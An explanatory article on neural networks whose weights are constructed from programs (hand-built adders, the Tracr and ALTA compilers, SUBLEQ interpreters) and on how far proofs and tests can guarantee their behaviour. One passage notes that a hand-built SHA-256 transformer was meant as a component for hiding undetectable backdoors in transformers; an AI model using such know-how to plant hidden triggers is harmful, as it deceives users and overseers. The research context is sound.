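# Neural networks built from programs, and how far their behavior can be guaranteed

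## Constructed networks and what counts as a guarantee

A neural network uses internal numbers, called weights, to turn input numbers into output numbers. Almost every network in use is a trained network, meaning that an automatic procedure adjusted its weights until the outputs fitted a set of examples or earned a high score. In a constructed network, a person or program instead works out weights that make the network carry out a chosen procedure. Constructed networks run on the same hardware and software as trained ones, and engineers can combine both in one system. Constructed networks are appealing for safety because a builder who knows what each weight is for can sometimes prove how the network will behave on every input in a stated set. Such proofs are mostly out of reach for large trained networks. The value of a proof depends on what it covers, however, and claims that a network is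 "exact" or "guaranteed" cover quite different things.

### What a network computes

The basic component of a neural network is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A layer is a set of units that share the same inputs. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) consists of several layers, with the outputs of each layer serving as the inputs of the next.

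Binary addition gives a network small enough to work out by hand. Adding on paper, one goes column by column from the right. Each column holds a bit *a* from the first number, a bit *b* from the second and a carry *c* from the column before, so the column total is 0, 1, 2 or 3. One writes down a 1 if the total is odd, and carries a 1 if it is at least 2. Three ReLU units are enough for this:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b + c)
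h₂ = ReLU(a + b + c − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

The output layer then computes the sum bit as h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ and the carry as h₂ − h₃.

| a + b + c | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | sum bit | carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight copies of this little network in a row, each passing its carry to the next, make an 8-bit adder. It takes two numbers between 0 and 255 and returns eight bits, discarding the carry out of the last column. So 20 + 30 comes out as 50, but 200 + 100 comes out as 44, because 300 needs a ninth bit, worth 256. Engineers call this overflow, and the eight output bits alone don't show whether it has happened.

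Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add a way of moving information around a sequence. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) treats this vector as a residual stream, which means that every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Later layers can then use information added by earlier ones. MLP blocks and attention blocks alternate. An MLP block works on each position separately and computes ReLU(xW₁)W₂, where x is the vector and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. An attention block moves information between positions. It computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q, keys K and values V are the vectors multiplied by three further tables of weights, and d is the number of entries in a key. The dot product of one position's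 query with another's key, divided by √d, gives a score, and each position's query is also scored against its own key. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values weighted by those shares.

In a transformer version of the adder, the sixteen bits might arrive as sixteen tokens. An attention block could fetch, for each bit of the first number, the matching bit of the second, and the three ReLU units could sit in the MLP block that follows. The fetching is slightly inexact, because softmax never gives a position a share of exactly zero. If the wanted position scores 10 and the fifteen others score 0, it gets a share of 0.9993, and a 1 may arrive as a little less than 1. This error is too small to matter for most purposes, but it matters a good deal for a proof.

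### Training, and what tests leave open

To train a network, an engineer picks its layout, a set of examples or a reward, and a measure of error. Gradient descent then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats, often millions of times. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares the weights to knobs that the procedure turns, and says that afterwards "no one can explain why a single number has its value". This is somewhat overstated, since Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, found that the language model GPT-6 Astra could identify the game Breakout from the 17,253 raw weights of a network that played it. But recognizing what a network is for is much easier than knowing what it will do on an input that nobody has tried.

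Training reduces a network's error on the training examples, but leaves its behavior on other inputs to chance or to influences that nobody chose. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1 percent of all possible inputs to act as an 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, subtracts and does a few similar operations. In three runs, it got between 42 and 54 percent of the unseen additions right. This may be due to the small share of inputs used for training, but a lack of examples is less likely to explain the results of their weekday network. Trained on dates from 1900 to 2099, it was close to perfect on other dates from the same two centuries, but scored between 7 and 15 percent on dates from other centuries, where guessing gives 14. Testing only on dates from the training range did not reveal this failure. Training does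 not always fail this way. The same team trained a network to check Sudoku grids, and it scored 100 percent on every kind of grid they tried.

But even a perfect score covers only the inputs that were tested. If the 8-bit adder gave the wrong answer for exactly one of its 65,536 possible input pairs, 20,000 random tests would miss the error about 74 percent of the time. If 20,000 tests find no errors, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most about ten pairs are wrong, and only if the tests pick pairs uniformly at random.

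Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on four constructed networks. They made 200 copies of each, altering one weight per copy, and found that 567 of the 800 copies gave a wrong answer on at least one input. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these 567 faulty copies. None of the 42 came from the arithmetic-logic unit, presumably because one bad weight in an adder makes many sums wrong. In a network that assigns internet addresses to output ports, the tests missed 29 of 158 faulty copies, since a single route may cover only a small part of the address space. Random testing therefore works well for some functions and badly for others, and it's not obvious in advance which kind a given function is.

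### Where constructed networks come from

The adder above is a constructed network whose weights a person worked out by hand. A compiler can also produce the weights by mechanically translating a program written in a formal language. Tracr does this for RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Since November 2026 there has been much interest in having language models write the weights, which Takehi and colleagues call weight-space programming. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) defines the practice strictly, requiring the language model to write the weights "with no gradient training and no fitting on data".

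In the experiments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the language model read a description in ordinary English and wrote a short Python script that filled in the weights, so it didn't have to write out thousands of numbers individually. They admit that this is close to compilation. However, one can check a compiler once and then trust its output for many programs, whereas each script from a language model is new and needs its own check.

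Weights produced this way look quite different from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 of 24 published transformers that language models had written for language tasks, and found that 99 percent of the parameters were exactly zero and 95 percent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The adder's weights, 1, 2, −1 and −2, also fit this pattern. The paper's hypothesis is that the language model first finds a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights, so the result is a program in the form of a network.

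Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that, for a rule that stands alone, running the program is simpler than constructing a network. They see a use for constructed networks when an engineer has to supply a network, for example for a chip that runs nothing else, or when researchers want a test case with a known answer. They also mention hybrid networks, which mix learned and exact parts. The hope of extending assurance to trained systems rests mostly on these hybrids.

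The idea is nearly as old as neural networks. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how to build logic gates out of simple threshold units, and hence how to imitate any machine with a fixed number of states. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, studied recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back in as inputs. They proved that such networks, with ordinary fractions as weights, can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal one. The 1995 journal version reduced this to 886. Compilers soon followed. Siegelmann (1994), in *Neural Programming Language*, defined a language and a way to translate it into networks, and Gruau, Ratajszczak and Wiber (1995), in *Fundamental study*, described a compiler for Pascal programs. Few of these researchers saw construction as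 a rival to learning. Siegelmann proposed the compiled network as a starting point for training, and in 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik compiled rules into initial weights, which they then trained. RASP brought the approach to transformers in 2021, and Tracr followed in 2023.

### Specification, domain and certificate

A specification is a precise statement of the output each input requires, or of a property that output must have. The domain is the set of inputs that a claim covers. A network is exact on a domain if it gives the specified output, with no margin of error, for every input in the domain. A certificate is a check that proves the network meets its specification on the whole domain.

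The adder shows why we have to state both the specification and the domain. If the specification is that the eight output bits give the ordinary sum of the two inputs, the adder is exact on the 32,896 pairs whose sum is at most 255 and wrong on the other 32,640. For example, it outputs 44 for 200 + 100. If the specification is the sum modulo 256, the same weights are exact on all 65,536 pairs, and 44 is the right answer.

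The simplest way to guarantee a network's behavior is to test it on every possible input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a constructed arithmetic-logic unit on every pair of 8-bit numbers with each of five operations, 327,680 inputs in all. It was right each time, and the check took 4.5 seconds. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, too many for any computer to test, but the network's structure makes a proof possible. A single column can be tested on all eight combinations of its two input bits and incoming carry. If it passes, every column that receives the right carry will produce the right sum bit and outgoing carry, so the whole answer will be right. This argument works for any width.

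No method can verify the behavior of every network. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that for their recurrent networks, it is undecidable whether a given unit ever outputs zero. A procedure that could always decide this would also decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible. A certificate therefore needs a finite domain or a structure that somebody understands.

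Certification also assumes that the specification is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that "a certified network is only as correct as its specification." Their example is a tax network with an outdated schedule, which would pass its check as readily as one with a current schedule.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a network passed tests on samples, and careful construction doesn't make that claim stronger. A constructed network in *Spec2Weights* that finds shortest paths through a graph passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but it is wrong for every distance of 4,097 or more. It starts with a value of 4,096 at the source and subtracts distance as it moves outwards. This value cannot go below zero, so all longer distances come out as 4,096. Small graphs never trigger this fault, which is much the same as the adder's overflow.

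A proof in exact arithmetic covers every input in the domain, but it assumes that the numbers in the network can have as many digits as necessary. The column-by-column argument for the adder is a proof of this kind. So is the Turing machine result, which depends much more heavily on that assumption. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of bits, a pile in which only the top item can be reached, in the value of a single unit. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1 and a stored 1 becomes the digit 3 in a base-4 fraction, so a stack with 1 on top of 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To find the top bit, the network computes 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25 and cuts this off at 1, so the top bit is 1. To remove it, the network computes 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack holding a single 0. This encoding requires fractions of unlimited length, but a number in float32, the 32-bit format in which many networks run, has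 24 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of twelve bits.

This is a reason to prove guarantees in the arithmetic the machine actually uses. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to extend their proofs to float32. If all weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms a unit adds never total more than 2²⁴, then no rounding occurs, whatever order the hardware adds them in. The largest such total is 1,279 in their arithmetic-logic unit and 9 in the hand-built adder. The proof assumes that every multiplication and addition uses at least float32 precision, but some fast modes on AI chips use shorter formats for part of the work.

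A different design for the adder can fail on real hardware even though it is correct in exact arithmetic. It gives the bits of each number the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and one unit adds everything up and outputs the total as a single number. This gives the right answer for all 65,536 pairs in exact arithmetic, with no overflow. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, has only eight significant binary digits and cannot represent 257, so 129 + 128 comes out as 256. A few tests on the actual chip would probably have exposed this error, which a proof in exact arithmetic could not, so a proof is not always better evidence than a test.

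The strongest claim concerns a system that contains the network. Suppose a trained network reads handwritten amounts from a form and passes them to the adder. The adder's certificate stops at the interface between them. If the first network passes on 200 and 100, the total is 44 again. This overflow is easy to detect, because the carry out of the last column is 1 exactly when the true sum is 256 or more. If the system raises an alarm whenever that carry is 1, one can prove, for all 65,536 pairs, that it either returns the true sum or raises the alarm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend guards of this kind for their own networks, which also fail silently outside their domains. For the shortest-path network, the guard flags any answer of 4,096, which causes a false alarm when the distance really is 4,096.

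Such a guard does not help if the trained reader mistakes a 17 for a 77, because both numbers lie inside the domain. The adder then computes a correct sum from the wrong input. Guaranteeing the system's result would require proving something about the reader, or showing that the rest of the system can tolerate its errors.

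## Compiling programs into transformer weights

A person can work out the weights of a three-unit adder by hand in a few minutes. A transformer that sorts a list is harder, because each weight has to match where other weights put their results. A compiler such as Tracr does this matching automatically.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Tracr uses as its source language. The paper's own tool turns a RASP program into a plan that gives the number of layers and the number of attention heads in each, but not the weights, which Tracr produces. (An attention block usually contains several heads, which each compute their own attention pattern in parallel.)

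### The operations of RASP

Data in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per position. A sequence operation, or s-op, takes the input and returns one value for each position. RASP has two built-in s-ops. For the input "hello", `tokens` returns [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` returns [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. These two correspond to the vectors that enter a transformer's first layer. The s-ops that a program builds from them correspond to what later layers add to the residual stream.

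An elementwise operation computes each position's new value from values already at that position. For "hello", `3 * indices` returns [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. These operations correspond to a transformer's MLP block, which also processes each position separately. RASP allows any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate practically all of them.

A selector determines which positions pass information to which others. The programmer supplies a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and the selector is the table of results. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "key < query", it looks like this:

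| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| query 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This corresponds to the attention pattern of one head, except that every entry is yes or no. This idealized form of attention, which uses only the selected positions, is called hard attention. The `aggregate` operation then averages the selected values in each row. Applied to the values [10, 20, 30], the table above gives [10, 15, 20], since the second row averages 10 and 20. A select-aggregate pair thus acts as an attention head, and it is the only way to move information between positions in RASP. To reverse a sequence, for example, a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end, then aggregates the tokens.

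RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. Because of these limits, one can work out from a program how many layers and heads the transformer needs. Weiss and colleagues checked these estimates by training transformers of the predicted size. On seven of eight tasks, the best network got at least 99.5 percent of its outputs right, and on the other it got 96 percent. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent, but accuracy at sorting fell only to 99.0 percent. The smaller sorting networks had apparently found a shortcut that works when the alphabet is limited. So a RASP program gives a size that is enough for the task, though a smaller network sometimes works too.

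### From program to weights in six steps

The main example of Lindner and colleagues is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1], and the selector and the averages come out as follows:

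| | x | a | c | x | average of `is_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr first traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.

In the second step, the compiler lists the values that each s-op can take. The list is finite because the user must fix a vocabulary and a maximum length in advance. If inputs have at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler needs the list to store the values. By default, it uses a categorical encoding, which has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the actual value and 0 in the others. The programmer can also choose a numerical encoding, which stores the value as a number in a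 single dimension. Averages require the numerical encoding, so `is_x` and `frac_prevs` both use it.

The third step translates each operation separately into a block of weights. Elementwise operations become MLPs. For categorical inputs, the MLP is a lookup table. For numerical inputs, the MLP's first layer sorts the number into one of several buckets placed around the values from step two, and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket.

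Tracr turns each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Because positions have categorical encodings, the weights that combine queries with keys can store the comparison as a table, with a 1 wherever the key position is at most the query position. The score for a query at position 2 and a key at position 1 is then the table's entry for that pair, which is 1. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, so softmax divides attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives almost none to the others.

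But some selectors have rows in which nothing is selected, and softmax shares must still add up to one. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with a special beginning-of-sequence token, and gives it a score of 1/2 before all scores are multiplied by 100. A selected position then scores 100, the special token 50 and an unselected position 0. The special token gets nearly all the attention if no other position is selected, and almost none otherwise.

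The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Finding the smallest arrangement is hard, so Tracr uses rules of thumb, which give a correct but sometimes needlessly large network. In `frac_prevs`, an MLP has to compute `is_x` before an attention head can average it. Tracr's networks always start with an attention block and then alternate between MLPs and attention blocks, so this one has, in order, an idle attention block, the MLP for `is_x`, the attention head and an idle MLP.

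In the fifth step, Tracr lays out the residual stream, reserving separate dimensions for each s-op throughout the network. `frac_prevs` needs 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the codes for tokens and positions and a constant 1 that supplies biases. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Up to this point, the compiler works in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension has a name. The last step merges blocks that run in parallel, splits the combined attention tables into the usual separate weights for queries, keys, values and outputs, and writes everything into a standard transformer.

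In the resulting network, every number in the residual stream has a known meaning. Lindner and colleagues wanted this so that researchers who develop tools for finding out what trained networks compute could first try them on a compiled network, where they already know what the network computes.

### How a transformer counts and sorts

An attention head can only average, so it cannot count selected positions directly. RASP's `selector_width` operation returns the number of selected positions in each row of a selector, and Tracr implements it with one head and one MLP. Here the beginning-of-sequence token gets the same score as a selected position, so if *w* positions are selected, it receives 1/(1 + *w*) of the attention. The head's values are 1 at this token and 0 everywhere else, so its output is *x* = 1/(1 + *w*). The MLP recovers the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1. With two selected positions,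 for example, the head outputs 1/3, and the MLP turns this into 2.

Sorting builds on this. The program `sort_unique`, given here with shorter variable names, sorts a sequence of distinct numbers:

```
less = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target = selector_width(less)
match = select(target, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For the input [30, 10, 20], two numbers are smaller than 30, none is smaller than 10 and one is smaller than 20, so `target`, the list of places where the numbers belong, is [2, 0, 1]. In the second selector, each place selects the number whose target matches it, so place 0 selects 10, and aggregating gives [10, 20, 30]. (Lindner and colleagues' listing has `<=` in the first line, which would also count each number itself and move everything one place too far. Their explanation describes the version above.) The compiled network uses two attention blocks and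 one working MLP.

The counting method becomes fragile for long sequences. The shares for counts of 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 1/3, but those for counts of 400 and 401 differ by only about six millionths. An MLP can distinguish such close values only if the rest of the network introduces very little error.

### What Tracr leaves out

Most transformers apply layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard average and spread. Tracr omits this step, which would disturb the compiled numbers because the rescaling of one dimension depends on the values in all the others. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), which studies a variant of RASP with only true and false values, avoids this problem by representing true as the pair (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). Vectors made of these pairs always have as many ones as zeros, so they all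 have the same average and spread, and normalization affects them all in the same way.

RASP lets programmers combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr doesn't allow this in general. Adding the scores of two selectors gives 2 to positions that both select, 1 to positions that only one selects, and 0 to the rest. This works for "and" if the beginning-of-sequence token has a score of 3/2, which only the positions scoring 2 exceed. For "or", positions scoring 1 and 2 should receive equal attention, but after the scores are multiplied by 100, those scoring 2 receive almost all of it. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the two selectors use separate inputs, no other choice of weights solves this, except for some very restricted kinds of selector. The programmer can instead compute pairs of values first and select on the pairs, but the number of dimensions multiplies, so two variables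 with ten values each need 100 dimensions for their pairs.

Tracr's attention also doesn't accept numerical queries or keys. The target positions in `sort_unique` are numbers, but they therefore need one dimension for every place in the sequence. Since no two s-ops share dimensions, even a variable that matters in only one layer takes up space in all of them. Trained networks use dimensions much more efficiently, and Lindner and colleagues trained a compression of `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6.

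Current language models have moved further from what the compilers assume. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that RASP and Tracr rely on biases in the MLPs and on a separate code for each absolute position. Many recent models have no such biases and encode positions by rotating the queries and keys. So one can't simply copy Tracr's weights into such a model, even if it has room for them.

Lindner and colleagues think that a better compiler could overcome most of these limits, but that fully featured language models will probably never be compiled with Tracr. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model or translation system in RASP, because nobody can write one as a program in any language. This seems to be the deeper obstacle, since a compiler needs an explicit procedure and we have trained networks for the tasks where nobody can write one.

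### Loops and rules in ALTA

A better compiler can still widen the range of procedures it can compile. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language whose programs can contain loops. Its compiler produces a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, with the same weights, until a stopping condition holds, so longer inputs need more passes but not more weights. A RASP program can also loop if it runs as a language model that writes intermediate results into its own text, which ALTA doesn't need to do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a version of RASP for models that produce one token at a time.

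The program for parity shows how the loop works. The task is to determine whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as its own bit, and a variable `done`, which starts as 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. In each pass, two attention heads fetch `parity` and `done` from the position to the left. If the left neighbor is done and the position itself isn't, it adds the neighbor's parity to its own, modulo 2, and sets `done` to 1. For the input 1, 0, 1:

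| | position 0 | position 1 | position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| after pass 1 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| after pass 2 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

The last position ends with 0, because the sequence contains an even number of ones. A sequence of N bits takes N − 1 passes.

ALTA compiles the step within each position into rules, with one MLP unit for each rule. One rule for parity sets a position's parity to 0 if the position's `done` is 0, its parity is 1, and its neighbor's `done` and parity are both 1. All variables have categorical encodings, so each of these four conditions corresponds to a dimension that is either 1 or 0. The unit adds up the four dimensions, subtracts 3 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so it outputs 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its output weights then change the stored parity by subtracting 1 from the dimension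 for "parity is 1" and adding 1 to the dimension for "parity is 0". Of the program's seven rules, two flip the parity, one sets `done`, and four clear the fetched values before the next pass.

Tracr would instead use a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values, which can become enormous. For a program that recognizes 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in its own variable, 1,000 rules are enough, but a full table has 26⁵ entries, or almost 12 million.

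Loops make the network deeper. Shaw and colleagues also give a parity program that needs only one layer. One head counts the ones, and the MLP looks up whether the count is odd. This needs a rule for every possible count, 31 rules in all for sequences with up to 20 ones. A version of the loop whose heads always attend to the position immediately to the left needs only seven rules at any length. Shaw and colleagues built ALTA largely to compare what a transformer can represent with what training finds. The number of passes hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to run the network at scale.

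### What has been compiled or built by hand, and how large it became

Most compiled programs are small exercises: reversing, counting, sorting, or listing tokens by frequency. Checking brackets is among the harder ones. A Dyck-*n* language consists of the correctly nested sequences of *n* kinds of brackets, so it includes "([])" but not "([)]". Lindner and colleagues compiled a program called `dyck-n`, which keeps a separate balance for each kind of bracket and requires that no balance ever goes negative and that all end at zero. This test also accepts "([)]", so the program recognizes an easier language, which Weiss and colleagues call Shuffle-Dyck, instead of Dyck-*n*.

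Weiss and colleagues also give a RASP program for checking that brackets match. It works out how deeply nested each bracket is and numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. In "(())()", the last bracket is the fourth one at depth 1, so its partner must be the third one at depth 1. The program then checks that every closing bracket is the same kind as its partner. It needs four layers with at most two heads each, however many kinds of brackets there are.

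The largest ALTA program solves SCAN, a test in which a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the rules keep the compiled network under 2,000 MLP units. The network needs up to 512 passes.

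A more demanding case is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles a message into a 256-bit fingerprint and is meant to be impossible to reverse. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a blog post, says its author needed the function as a component for hiding undetectable backdoors in transformers. The author had already written SHA-256 in RASP, but Tracr didn't support some of the operations. Tracr's networks also became so inaccurate above about 400 tokens that ones and zeros were indistinguishable, and SHA-256 processes blocks of 512 bits.

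The author designed the layers by hand. Each variable occupies a dimension of the residual stream, attention shifts bits along the sequence, and MLPs perform logic. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both bits are 1. To add 32-bit numbers, the network adds them without carrying, then computes the carries, shifts them one place and adds them in, repeating this for 32 rounds. It can't stop early, even if there is nothing left to carry. A simple template language expands the full algorithm into a 26,000-line Python file.

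The network is very deep. A single addition takes 784 attention and MLP blocks, by a count of the published code, whereas an ordinary processor adds two 32-bit numbers in one instruction. The standard algorithm performs about 600 additions for a short message, so if the program follows it directly, the additions alone take some 470,000 blocks. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 192. The post describes the network as just "the first thing that worked", and a careful design would be far smaller.

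| Task | Tool | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | Tracr | 14 residual dimensions, 1 working head, 1 working MLP |
| Sorting distinct numbers | Tracr | 2 attention blocks, 1 working MLP |
| Nested brackets | RASP (plan only) | 4 layers, at most 2 heads in each |
| Parity of N bits | ALTA | 7 MLP units, 2 heads, N − 1 passes |
| Adding N-digit numbers | ALTA | 884 MLP units, 6 heads, N + 2 passes |
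| SCAN commands | ALTA | under 2,000 MLP units, 13 heads, up to 512 passes |
| SHA-256 | by hand | 784 blocks for each 32-bit addition |

Many other RASP programs have never been compiled into weights. For example, *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) solves a language task with a hand-written program that runs in the RASP interpreter. The paper describes RASP only as "theoretically compilable" to weights. In a newer approach, a language model writes the RASP program and Tracr compiles it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Tracr-Bench, a 2024 collection of test networks made this way.

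### Whether the translation itself is proved

Tracr comes with no proof that it translates every program correctly, only automated tests that DeepMind supplies with the code. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) notes that the translation is also approximate by design, because the MLPs only approximate the functions in the program.

For ALTA, Shaw and colleagues show that if all variables are categorical and their encodings are exact, the MLP step is exact too. Each unit outputs exactly 1 or 0, and the new encodings are what the rules require. The attention step still uses softmax, so they claim only that the whole network matches the program up to numerical approximation. Beyond this they rely on tests, in which the compiled adder was right on every sampled pair of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and the SCAN network was right on every example in the dataset.

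Full proofs exist for more restricted programming languages. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* proves that for every program in its variant of RASP there is a transformer that recognizes the same language, and vice versa. But these transformers use hard attention, which real transformers only approximate. *Counting Like Transformers* defines a variant that compiles exactly into transformers with softmax attention, by leaving out the parts of RASP that softmax attention isn't known to reproduce exactly.

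A proof that a construction is correct doesn't rule out mistakes in the software that implements it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that its transformers can simulate Turing machines. It then compiles randomly chosen machines into networks and checks that the networks produce the right sequence of tokens.

A small network can be verified without proving the compiler correct, by testing the network on every possible input. For `frac_prevs`, there are only 340 sequences of one to four tokens over a vocabulary of four letters. SHA-256 has far too many possible inputs for this. The blog post calls its network correct "100% of the time", but its only evidence for the complete function is that the fingerprint for the message "hello world" matches the one from Python's standard library. One match is better evidence here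 than it would be for most functions, because SHA-256 repeatedly mixes every bit into the result, so almost any faulty operation would have changed the fingerprint. But the test could have missed a fault that appears only for certain patterns of bits, such as an unusually long chain of carries.

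## Interpreters built into transformer weights

Tracr and ALTA produce a new set of weights for every program. A transformer can instead be built as an interpreter, which is software that reads a program as a list of instructions and carries them out one at a time. Its weights contain only the rules for carrying out instructions, and the program arrives with the input, so the same weights can run different programs. A single proof about the weights can then cover every program that fits in the input.

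### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for a transformer that interprets programs supplied in its input. The transformer is looped, meaning the last layer's output becomes the first layer's input on the next pass. The input is a table with one column per position. The first columns are a scratchpad for intermediate results, the next hold the memory, and the rest hold the program, one instruction per column. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction.

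There is only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c, and otherwise it continues with the next one. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to compute anything that a computer can. Addition, for example, takes two subtractions and a third to clean up. Suppose that x is 3, y is 4 and z is 0:

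| Instruction | Effect | Next |
|---|---|---|
| 1: SUBLEQ(x, z, 2) | z = 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 |
| 2: SUBLEQ(z, y, 3) | y = 4 − (−3) = 7 | 3 |
| 3: SUBLEQ(z, z, end) | z = −3 − (−3) = 0 | end |

To find things in the table, the network gives every column an address, which is the column's number in binary with −1 in place of 0. The scratchpad holds a program counter, the address of the next instruction. In the first layer, an attention head compares the program counter with the addresses of all the columns. If there are 1,024 columns, each address has ten entries, so the dot product is 10 for the right column and at most 8 for any other. Multiplying the scores by 10 widens this gap to 20, and softmax then gives each wrong column at most about two billionths of the attention. (The scratchpad column also matches itself, so the head returns the average of the new content and the old. The MLP doubles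 this and subtracts the old content.)

The instruction that arrives in the scratchpad consists of three addresses. Two heads in the second layer use the first two addresses to fetch the numbers. Three layers do the subtraction, one writes the result back to memory, and three more work out where the program goes next. They first compute a flag *f*, which is 1 if the result was zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Each bit of the new program counter is then

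2 ReLU(n − f) + 2 ReLU(c − (1 − f)) − 1

where *n* is the corresponding bit of the next instruction's address and *c* that of the jump target. If *f* is 1, the first term is always zero and the rest gives *c*. If *f* is 0, the second term is always zero and the rest gives *n*.

The tenth and last layer removes the small errors that softmax leaves behind, which could otherwise build up over thousands of passes. Every entry in the table should be −1, 0 or 1, so a few ReLU units can move each entry to the right value if the error stays below a fixed limit of less than one half. If the table is exactly right before a pass, it is therefore exactly right afterwards, which proves by induction that it stays right for programs of any length. In an earlier version, Giannou and colleagues count nine layers and ignore the softmax error because it can be made arbitrarily small. To stop, a program ends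 with an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself, so further passes change nothing.

Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible instruction, FLEQ, which can apply any function from a fixed list, such as matrix multiplication or a square root. Its results needn't be whole numbers, so the last layer can't correct them, and the proofs only bound the error. With *m* attention heads, for example, the error in a square root is at most proportional to 1/*m*.

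### More instructions in fewer layers

Later constructions are smaller or more capable. Shaw and colleagues' ALTA interpreter needs only three layers for each SUBLEQ instruction and lets programs overwrite their own instructions, which the original doesn't allow. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) uses no attention, only a 23-layer MLP that processes one bit per loop.

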